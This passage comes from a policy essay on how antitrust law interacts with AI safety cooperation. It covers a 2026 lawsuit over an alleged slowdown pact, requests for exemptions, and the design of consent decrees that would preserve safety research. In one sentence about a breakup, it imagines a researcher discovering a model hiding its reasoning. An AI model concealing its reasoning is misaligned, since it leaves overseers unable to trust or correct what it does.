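An agreed pause could also weaken testing. If a failed test would stop a developer's most important project, its managers would have a reason to run fewer tests or choose easier ones. An outside auditor would reduce this problem and some of the legal risk, but only if the auditor chose the tests.

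Even an agreement that would eventually survive in court could be expensive to defend. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a one-year slowdown made the service worth 5% less to them. Each loses $12, for a total of $120 million, which the court triples to $360 million. The research act wouldn't reduce the damages, because it doesn't cover limits on output. A company's lawyers might advise against an agreement that has a good chance of being legal if losing in court would cost that much.

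### The waiver request and the lawsuit

These questions became practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Amodei didn't call for a halt to training, and he acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

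He suggested that the US government mediate the discussions, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", AP reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the work didn't need to wait for an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He argued that existing law allowed this, citing airlines, which may share sensitive information to improve safety, according to Yildirim.

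An AI developer could cite the airline comparison to defend sharing information about a dangerous fault. The comparison would be weak support for an agreement to release better models more slowly, because airlines that tell one another about a faulty part aren't agreeing to run fewer flights.

On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed class action on behalf of the companies' paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs say that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this reduced the value of subscriptions. They want triple damages and an order to stop the conduct.

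The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, without any leaked documents or inside witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew their conduct might be illegal.

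An executive can publicly agree that AI should develop more slowly without promising a competitor anything, and the published statements set no release dates or common limits. OpenAI's confirmation that the companies were working together is stronger evidence of contact, but they could have been discussing tests or security. The plaintiffs will need to show what the companies agreed to do. Even if a court applied the per se rule, the plaintiffs would have to prove a loss to collect damages.

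The lawsuit could affect safety research before any judgment. If asking for a waiver can be used as evidence of guilt, other developers may stop asking publicly whether their plans are legal. They may also keep fewer notes of safety meetings or avoid the meetings. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for AI rules. The suit therefore leaves developers free to pursue the same precautions through legislation.

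There was no ruling on the claims as of early December 2026. The White House accord of 29 September doesn't settle the dispute because it doesn't limit the pace of development.

### The government's response

Some members of Congress were working on an antitrust exemption well before Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill at one stage of the 2026 negotiations. In July, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill to ease cooperation on security risks.

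The Trump administration was less receptive. Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulation could keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones coordinate. Attorney General Todd Blanche declined to prejudge the question. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to build a barrier around their business. Law360 says the companies sought a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, much more than the waiver for certain conversations in Amodei's essay.

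By November Amodei was concentrating on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a new AI law. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include compulsory testing, outside evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Legislation avoids much of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with its competitors. The government would also set the limit, instead of the companies that would profit from a lenient one.

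### Exemption, guidance or neither

Felstead makes the most detailed case for legal protection, though he doesn't want a general antitrust exemption for AI developers. He argues that legal uncertainty can deter cooperation that a court would eventually approve, especially when companies already feel pressure to put products ahead of safety. He would amend the research act to let companies agree to limit output in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. These agreements would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. He would also exempt exchanges of safety information, as Congress did for information about cyber threats.

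There is limited evidence that antitrust law now prevents much safety research. Anthropic has repeatedly asked for clearer rules, but companies that want an exemption have a reason to emphasise their legal fears. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also worked together without an exemption. A survey of which joint projects companies cancelled, and why, would be much better evidence than their general complaints.

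Opponents think an exemption would protect the developers more than the public. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse, though they also propose a way to organise safety talks until the US government takes the lead. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, argues that the largest laboratories want to write safety rules for everyone else, and described the result as "a cartel by another name". Cohere competes with those laboratories, so Gomez also has a commercial interest. But a safety standard that only the richest companies can afford would still reduce competition, even if that wasn't the intention.

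The car makers' case partly supports opponents of an exemption, because exempting all joint safety work could have legalised an agreement to fit pollution controls late, as long as the companies presented it as joint research. The case is a weaker argument against an exemption limited to information about dangerous faults, because the alleged harm came mainly from agreements on timing and effort.

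For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of experts whether developers need special protection to slow down together for safety. The most common answer was that no exemption was needed but that guidance would be useful. Two of the published answers suggested business review letters. One of these called for "prompt (!)" replies and also warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their comments without names or a count, so the results are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is among specialists.

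One contributor favoured guidance because agencies can change or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The contributor also objected to letting enforcers weigh lost competition against added safety, because the engineers' case may forbid it and enforcers aren't trained to do it. That objection is serious when a letter would approve a slowdown, but weaker when it would approve joint testing, because the agency could then ask the familiar question of whether companies are sharing more commercial information than the tests require.

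Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and pooled research, since existing law is already fairly lenient toward them. It would offer less protection for an agreed slowdown, because subscribers and states could still sue. Developers that want a binding common limit on their pace would probably need Congress to impose it or to exempt it explicitly.

### A decree against one developer and the joint bodies it belongs to

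A decree could restrict joint work even if the case had nothing to do with safety. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which leading developers cooperate on safety. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum has a fund for independent safety research. Since March 2025, it has also had an agreement under which members can voluntarily share information, but it has published few details of how the sharing works.

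If a court barred one member of the information-sharing agreement from exchanging confidential technical information with competitors, as the 1969 decree barred the car makers, that company might have to leave the agreement. With six members, there are 15 pairs of companies that can warn each other of a danger, and losing one member would reduce that to ten. The effect would be worse if the departing company had the most widely used model, because it would probably see the most failures.

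A company under an antitrust decree might withdraw even from joint safety work that the decree allowed. Violating a court order can lead to penalties for contempt, so the company's lawyers would want to check agendas, attend meetings and approve each exchange. Such review is tolerable for a research grant but could delay a warning about a fast-moving attack until it was too late. A joint research fund would be less affected than an information-sharing agreement, since a member can pay for independent research without learning its competitors' secrets.

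A ban on joint statements to regulators could also help an AI regulator learn how soon each developer could meet a new safety standard. Each would have to give its own answer, so a company that could meet the standard in three months would find it harder to delay by citing an industry estimate of two years. But the ban would stop the forum from giving regulators technical advice on behalf of the defendant and its other members, so an order should at least let a regulator ask for a joint answer, as the car makers' decree did.

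Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the forum and have also invested in other members. A court worried about investors' influence might order them to sell those stakes and forbid them to receive confidential information from the developers they had backed. Unless the order distinguished safety warnings from business plans, it could stop Anthropic from telling Amazon about a dangerous fault in a model that Amazon sells through its cloud service.

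A breakup would replace one large member of a joint research body with several smaller ones. Suppose Alder belongs to a six-member body whose members split a $24 million annual research fund equally, paying $4 million each. A court splits Alder into three, and all three successors join. Each of the eight members now pays $3 million, so Alder's successors pay $9 million in total instead of $4 million, although their combined revenue may be no higher. Equal shares helped hold Bellcore together while its owners were similar in size and didn't compete much. Alder's successors, however, would have a reason to leave, or to let one of them join and pass the results to the other two. Charging members according to revenue would remove that reason.

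Researchers at the successor companies would also have to treat their former colleagues as competitors. Before the breakup, an Alder researcher who found that a model was hiding its reasoning could show the evidence to anyone in the company. Afterwards, the same conversation might reveal one successor's training method or release plans to another. A decree could exempt safety exchanges, but the exemption would mainly protect the successors from accusations of breaking the decree. A subscriber who thought the successors had agreed to slow down could still sue them under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

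## Drafting terms that protect safety research and checking the result

An exemption for safety exchanges is one of several clauses that could limit the damage an antitrust order does to safety research. Parties who settle have more freedom in drafting these clauses than a judge who imposes an order after a trial.

### What a court may order, and what a settlement can add

Safety research isn't one of the aims of an antitrust remedy, but an order can cover more than the conduct that broke the law. Microsoft had to disclose technical information to rivals even though its secrecy had played no part in the finding against it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted in the Google search case. The courts refused to make Microsoft distribute Java, a rival technology it had harmed, because that would have favoured one competitor.

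Under the same opinion, judges should be wary of remedies that could stifle innovation. It cites a 1911 ruling that a remedy should injure the general public as little as possible. A judge can therefore more easily drop or soften a term that would damage safety research than add one to increase it. Judge Mehta refused even to make Google report its investments because he saw no connection between them and its illegal conduct, according to extracts in Picker (2025), in *Antitrust Fall 2025*. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reads his ruling as a warning against using remedies to pursue broader policy goals. A safety clause has the best chance of being adopted if it repairs harm from the violation or limits harm from the remedy.

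In *Firefighters v. Cleveland*, a 1986 case about promotions in a fire department, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a settlement entered as a consent decree may give broader relief than a judge could have ordered after a trial. The decree must still fall within the general scope of the complaint, serve the aims of the law on which the complaint is based and not break that law. A government that wants safety terms should therefore include the relevant facts in its complaint, for example by alleging that exclusive contracts kept independent safety tools off the market. A decree also can't impose duties on anyone who hasn't agreed to it.

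When the federal government settles a civil antitrust case, a judge must decide whether the decree is in the public interest. The Tunney Act of 1974, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), gives the public at least 60 days to comment and lets the judge appoint expert advisers. In 2004, Congress narrowed one part of the test by changing "any other considerations" to "any other competitive considerations". But the judge must still weigh the decree's effect on "the public generally", so safety researchers could reasonably submit evidence of the damage a decree would likely do. Judge Greene used this review to demand changes to the Bell settlement before he approved it.

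Congress passed the Tunney Act after President Nixon intervened in a case against the conglomerate ITT, which had pledged $400,000 to support his re-election. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger enforcement, calls such an arrangement a side deal, in which officials give up relief for the public in exchange for something they want themselves. Safety terms could become part of a similar deal. A developer might offer $50 million for safety research to keep an exclusive contract worth billions, much as AT&T gave up patents in 1956 and kept its equipment monopoly. A simple safeguard is to delete the safety clauses from the draft and ask whether the rest would still restore competition.

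In the European Union, the Commission can make a company's commitments binding without proving a violation or getting a judge's approval, though the decision can be challenged in court. The Commission must invite comments for at least a month. If a company breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The EU's top court accepted in its 2010 *Alrosa* judgment that commitments may go beyond what the Commission could have imposed. Commitments must still address a competition concern, so a safety clause needs much the same justification as in the United States.

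### Protecting money, staff and computing power

The closest precedent for a minimum safety budget is an investment commitment made in a British merger. Vodafone and Three promised to invest £11 billion in their combined mobile network, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) saw a significant risk that they would scale back the plan, according to Clifford Chance's *CMA clears Vodafone UK merger* (2024). The CMA cleared the merger only after the companies made a binding commitment to carry out the plan over eight years. The merged company must publish annual progress reports, and the CMA and the telecoms regulator oversee the commitment, according to the CMA's *How we investigated the Vodafone / Three merger*.

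That commitment had a competition purpose, because a better network was supposed to make up for the loss of a competitor. A regulator could use the same logic if two AI developers wanted to merge and promised better safety research as a result. An American judge would probably not impose a budget after a monopolisation trial, so the developer would have to agree to one.

A minimum budget would give long-term projects some protection while a firm adjusts to lower income, but a fixed sum loses value as costs rise. If Alder had to keep spending $90 million a year and researchers' pay rose by 10% a year, the money would pay for 25% less work after three years. A share of revenue would be worse, because it would fall when the order reduced sales. A better minimum would be set in staff time and chip hours, with a separate minimum for long-term work. Without the separate minimum, Alder could keep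 120 safety researchers but move all 36 who do long-term work to product safeguards.

The obvious way to evade a minimum safety budget is to relabel other spending as safety research. The Telecoms.com article *Vodafone Three merger formally approved subject only to the expected behavioural remedies* predicted that the merged company's accountants would classify as much spending as possible as investment. At Alder, the wider staff count and the project list would expose relabelling. Inflated prices are harder to spot. If an affiliated cloud company billed Alder $15 million for $10 million of computing, the safety budget would rise by $5 million without funding any extra experiments. An auditor could check for this by comparing the price Alder pays per chip hour with what outside customers pay.

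A minimum budget also can't make managers care about the results. A. Michael Noll, who once worked at Bell Labs, wrote in a column for Fierce Network that research "cannot be forced upon a company". A budget rule therefore works best as a temporary measure lasting two or three years, until a company has new customers or investors.

If a court breaks up a developer, it also has to divide the safety team. The *Modification of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982), which broke up the Bell System, offers useful wording. It required AT&T to transfer enough facilities, staff, systems and rights to technical information for the local companies to work independently, and "technical information" included trade secrets and employee training. Until September 1987, AT&T and Bell Labs also had to give priority to any research and support the local companies ordered to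 meet the decree's requirements. The decree set the local companies' debt, generally at about 45% of their capital, so that AT&T couldn't overload them with it.

An AI decree could similarly give each successor a copy of the safety tools, a share of the chips, enough cash and a few years of technical support. But the old management might keep the best people and equipment for its favoured successor. The decree should therefore divide computing power according to the chips' performance on a standard test, because with equal chip hours, a successor whose chips were half as fast could run only half as many experiments. It can't force researchers to move, but it can require that any retention bonus be paid whichever successor they join. An outside reviewer could then compare the teams' experience and past work.

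A levy would spread the cost across the industry. In 1991, Noll proposed a national telecommunications research institute funded by a tax on every service provider's gross revenue. Such a tax would deal with free-riding because companies that did no research would also pay. An institute would also survive the sale or breakup of any one company, whereas Bellcore's owners sold it once they became rivals.

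A consent decree can't create such a levy for AI, since it can't bind the defendant's rivals. Suppose five developers have combined annual revenue of $100 billion. If Congress taxed them all at 0.1%, it would raise $100 million a year. A decree that applied the same rate to only one developer, with a fifth of that revenue, would raise $20 million and put that developer at a disadvantage. The developer might also cut its own safety research by $20 million, so the check should cover its total spending on safety research. A company that sold AI as part of a larger subscription could avoid some of the levy by assigning most of the price to other products. Rapid growth in AI use with little growth in reported AI revenue would be a warning sign of this.

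An independent institute would also need access to frontier models, or it could do only the research that outsiders already do. In his later column, Noll put more weight on companies' own laboratories, which he thought benefited from contact with practical problems. He opposed a new government agency to coordinate research and instead suggested tax credits, public money and conditions on acquisitions.

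### Protecting publication, access and joint work

A duty to publish safety findings would counter the secrecy that a breakup or licence might encourage. A judge would want the duty to have a clear link to competition, as Microsoft's disclosures did.

The duty should cover completed projects, including those that found nothing, because a firm could avoid a duty limited to papers by not writing any. The firm should tell other developers about a dangerous fault at once, but it could keep a method that helps it win customers private for a year, which would preserve some of its reason to develop the method.

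Some findings would help attackers, so the duty needs a security exception. The Google search order is a partial model. According to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, it lets the technical committee recommend data-security standards. A developer that could decide what was too dangerous to publish might withhold embarrassing results, so developers should have to file every finding with a security-cleared reviewer, who could approve a delay of six months at a time. Developers could still publish papers too vague to be useful, so the reviewer should ask outside researchers to repeat a sample of the results. A sudden rise in delay requests would be another reason to investigate.

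Outside researchers may already have agreements with a developer when a court restructures it. A clause on continued access would make every successor honour those agreements and extend them to new models. This clause would be easier to justify than a new right of access because it only prevents the remedy from causing a loss. The developer could evade the clause by approving researchers slowly or offering them an outdated model. A log should therefore record the days from application to first experiment and the age of the model. The order could also ban using the model's answers to train a competing model, as the Google order bans competitors from training language models on the search results they buy.

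Permission for joint research needs to be specific enough for company lawyers to rely on. According to Just Security, existing law is too unclear for that when the work concerns security. The Bell decree expressly allowed the local companies to share the cost of a central technical organisation. An AI decree could similarly list permitted activities, such as testing one another's models or reporting faults, and state that the permission does not cover prices or release dates.

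Companies could use permitted meetings to agree to delay releases. An antitrust lawyer should attend, and enforcers should look into cases where several companies postpone releases around the same time soon after a meeting. If the companies start no joint projects, the permission may be too narrow.

### Review and expiry

The Department of Justice decided in 1979 that permanent decrees weren't in the public interest, and has since limited new ones to ten years. In 2018 it began asking courts to end old judgments in batches (Department of Justice, 2018). Courts can also change a decree when the law or the facts change, so whoever drafts a safety clause needn't predict ten years of AI development.

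The Bell decree had two rules for ending its restrictions. AT&T could apply to end its ban on electronic publishing after seven years, and the judge had to agree unless competitive conditions clearly required an extension. The local companies' bans on entering other markets had no such date, and a company that wanted one lifted had to show that it couldn't use its monopoly to harm competition in that market. A minimum safety budget suits the first rule, because it should end unless someone shows that the firm still needs it. If the developer broke the law by blocking researcher access, the second rule is a better fit for a requirement to provide it.

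A review every two years and expiry after five would be reasonable for most AI clauses. A firm might postpone sensitive projects until its duty to publish ended, in which case the project list would show many starts soon after the expiry date. To discourage delay, the five years should begin when the firm first provides working tools or access, not when the judge signs the order.

### Designing the check

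A monitoring plan should fix its definitions before anyone knows the results. The two years of baseline figures should predate the government's complaint, because companies often change their behaviour before a judgment. AT&T, for example, seems to have delayed patent applications before the 1956 decree.

| Measure | Compare with | Who sees the details |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff, with long-term work counted separately | Staff counts and job advertisements at rivals | Monitoring committee |
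| Completed projects and the share published | The firm's own past, and rivals' papers | Committee, with totals made public |
| Computing for safety experiments | The firm's own past | Committee only |
| Outside groups using the firm's tools | Use of rivals' tools | Everyone |
| Waiting time for researchers, and age of the model they get | Voluntary schemes at other developers | Committee and researchers |

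A decree can't make developers outside the case open their records, so comparisons with them have to use public information collected in the same way for every firm. Staff who change jobs can also distort the comparison. Suppose Alder and a rival each have 120 safety researchers, and ten move from Alder to the rival. Alder now has 110 and the rival 130, so Alder appears to be 20 behind, although the field has lost nobody. The committee should track such moves and also report the combined total.

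Google's technical committee is a partial model for the group that reviews the results. Its members can't have worked for Google or its rivals within a set period, and they can see source code under confidentiality rules, according to PYMNTS. In AI safety, a strict version of the employment rule would exclude many of the people best able to judge the work. A committee could include university researchers, an auditor, and one or two non-voting members who recently worked in the industry and have sold their shares. Enforcers would keep the power to investigate. The Bell decree let the Justice Department interview staff, copy records and demand written reports under oath.

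The order should also state in advance what happens after a bad result. For example, the committee could open an inquiry if safety staff fell more than 5% behind the comparison firms at two half-yearly counts in a row. An automatic fine would give the firm a stronger reason to manipulate the count than an inquiry would.

### A worked example

Suppose a court orders Alder to share its safety tools. Two years later Alder still has 120 core safety staff, but its output of safety papers has fallen from 40 a year to 20. The number of outside groups using its tools has risen from 15 to 30. An official who wanted a single score could combine these results in several ways, with each baseline set at 100:

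| Method | Score after two years |
|---|---|
| Simple average of the three | 117 |
| Geometric mean, which multiplies the three and takes the cube root | 100 |
| Average with weights of 40% for staff, 50% for papers and 10% for tools | 85 |

The supply of safety research appears to have risen by 17%, stayed the same or fallen by 15%, depending only on how much weight each measure is given. More accurate data therefore wouldn't settle the matter.

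The committee can learn more by asking why the number of papers fell. Before the order, Alder published 60% of its completed projects within a year. If each paper reported one project, Alder was completing about 67 projects a year. If it still completes 67 but publishes only 20, the share published has fallen to 30%, and Alder is probably keeping results secret. If it completes only 33, the share is still about 60%, and the team is finishing less research. A publication duty would help in the first case but not in the second.

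Supporting the new users might explain part of a real slowdown. If each of the 15 extra groups takes up the time of two Alder researchers, 30 of the 120 are no longer doing their own projects. That would account for about ten fewer papers, or half the total fall. But if papers at the comparison firms fell by 40% over the same two years, Alder's output would probably have dropped to 24 without the order, so the order may have reduced it by only four more papers.

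The value of the tools depends on who uses them. If most of the new users are companies fixing faults in their own products, customers may be safer but the field gains little new knowledge. If the new users publish 25 safety papers a year that they couldn't have written otherwise, they and Alder together publish 45, more than Alder published before. The headcount of 120 may also not show a change in the kind of research, such as a drop from 36 to 18 in the number of people doing long-term work.

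The committee should therefore report each result separately and say which explanations it has ruled out. The judge can then decide whether Alder broke a particular clause, and the public can debate whether wider use of the tools was worth the loss of papers.

### When public funding or regulation works better

Decree clauses are most useful when the antitrust order itself endangers safety research. A research grant can't ensure that a safety team is divided fairly between two successor companies, and a general AI law is unlikely to address one company's breakup. Clauses are a poor way to fix a shortage of safety research that existed before the case, because they cover one company for a limited time and depend on the government winning or settling.

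Public funding is better for long-term research that no customer wants to buy. It doesn't depend on a developer's profits, and the government can choose projects without tying them to an antitrust violation. But money alone doesn't give researchers access to frontier models, and a legislature can cut the funding in any year. The legal and policy publication Lawfare called it unclear whether Congress would soon support AI research as it had supported other work.

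Regulation is better than an antitrust decree when every developer should meet the same standard. Suppose five developers each have 120 safety researchers. A decree that made one of them expand its team by 10% would add 12 people, or 2% of the total, and raise only that company's costs. A rule for all five would add 60 people without giving any of them an advantage. A specialist regulator can also update its tests as models change. The Supreme Court has warned that an antitrust court is unlikely to be good at day-to-day enforcement of a detailed decree. In a 2018 speech, a Justice Department official said the department wanted decrees to be "more enforceable and less regulatory".

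The choice depends partly on whether such rules exist. The EU already requires safety testing of the riskiest general-purpose models. In the United States, a White House executive order, a proposal from OpenAI and a bipartisan draft bill appeared at about the same time in June 2026 (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). A month earlier, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let federal officials test new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). That agreement covered three companies without a lawsuit, but it is less secure than a law because a company may be able to withdraw.

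A decree can allow for later legislation. Its publication and access clauses could end once a law imposed equivalent duties on every developer. The terms for dividing staff and computing power could stay in force until the successors no longer needed them.
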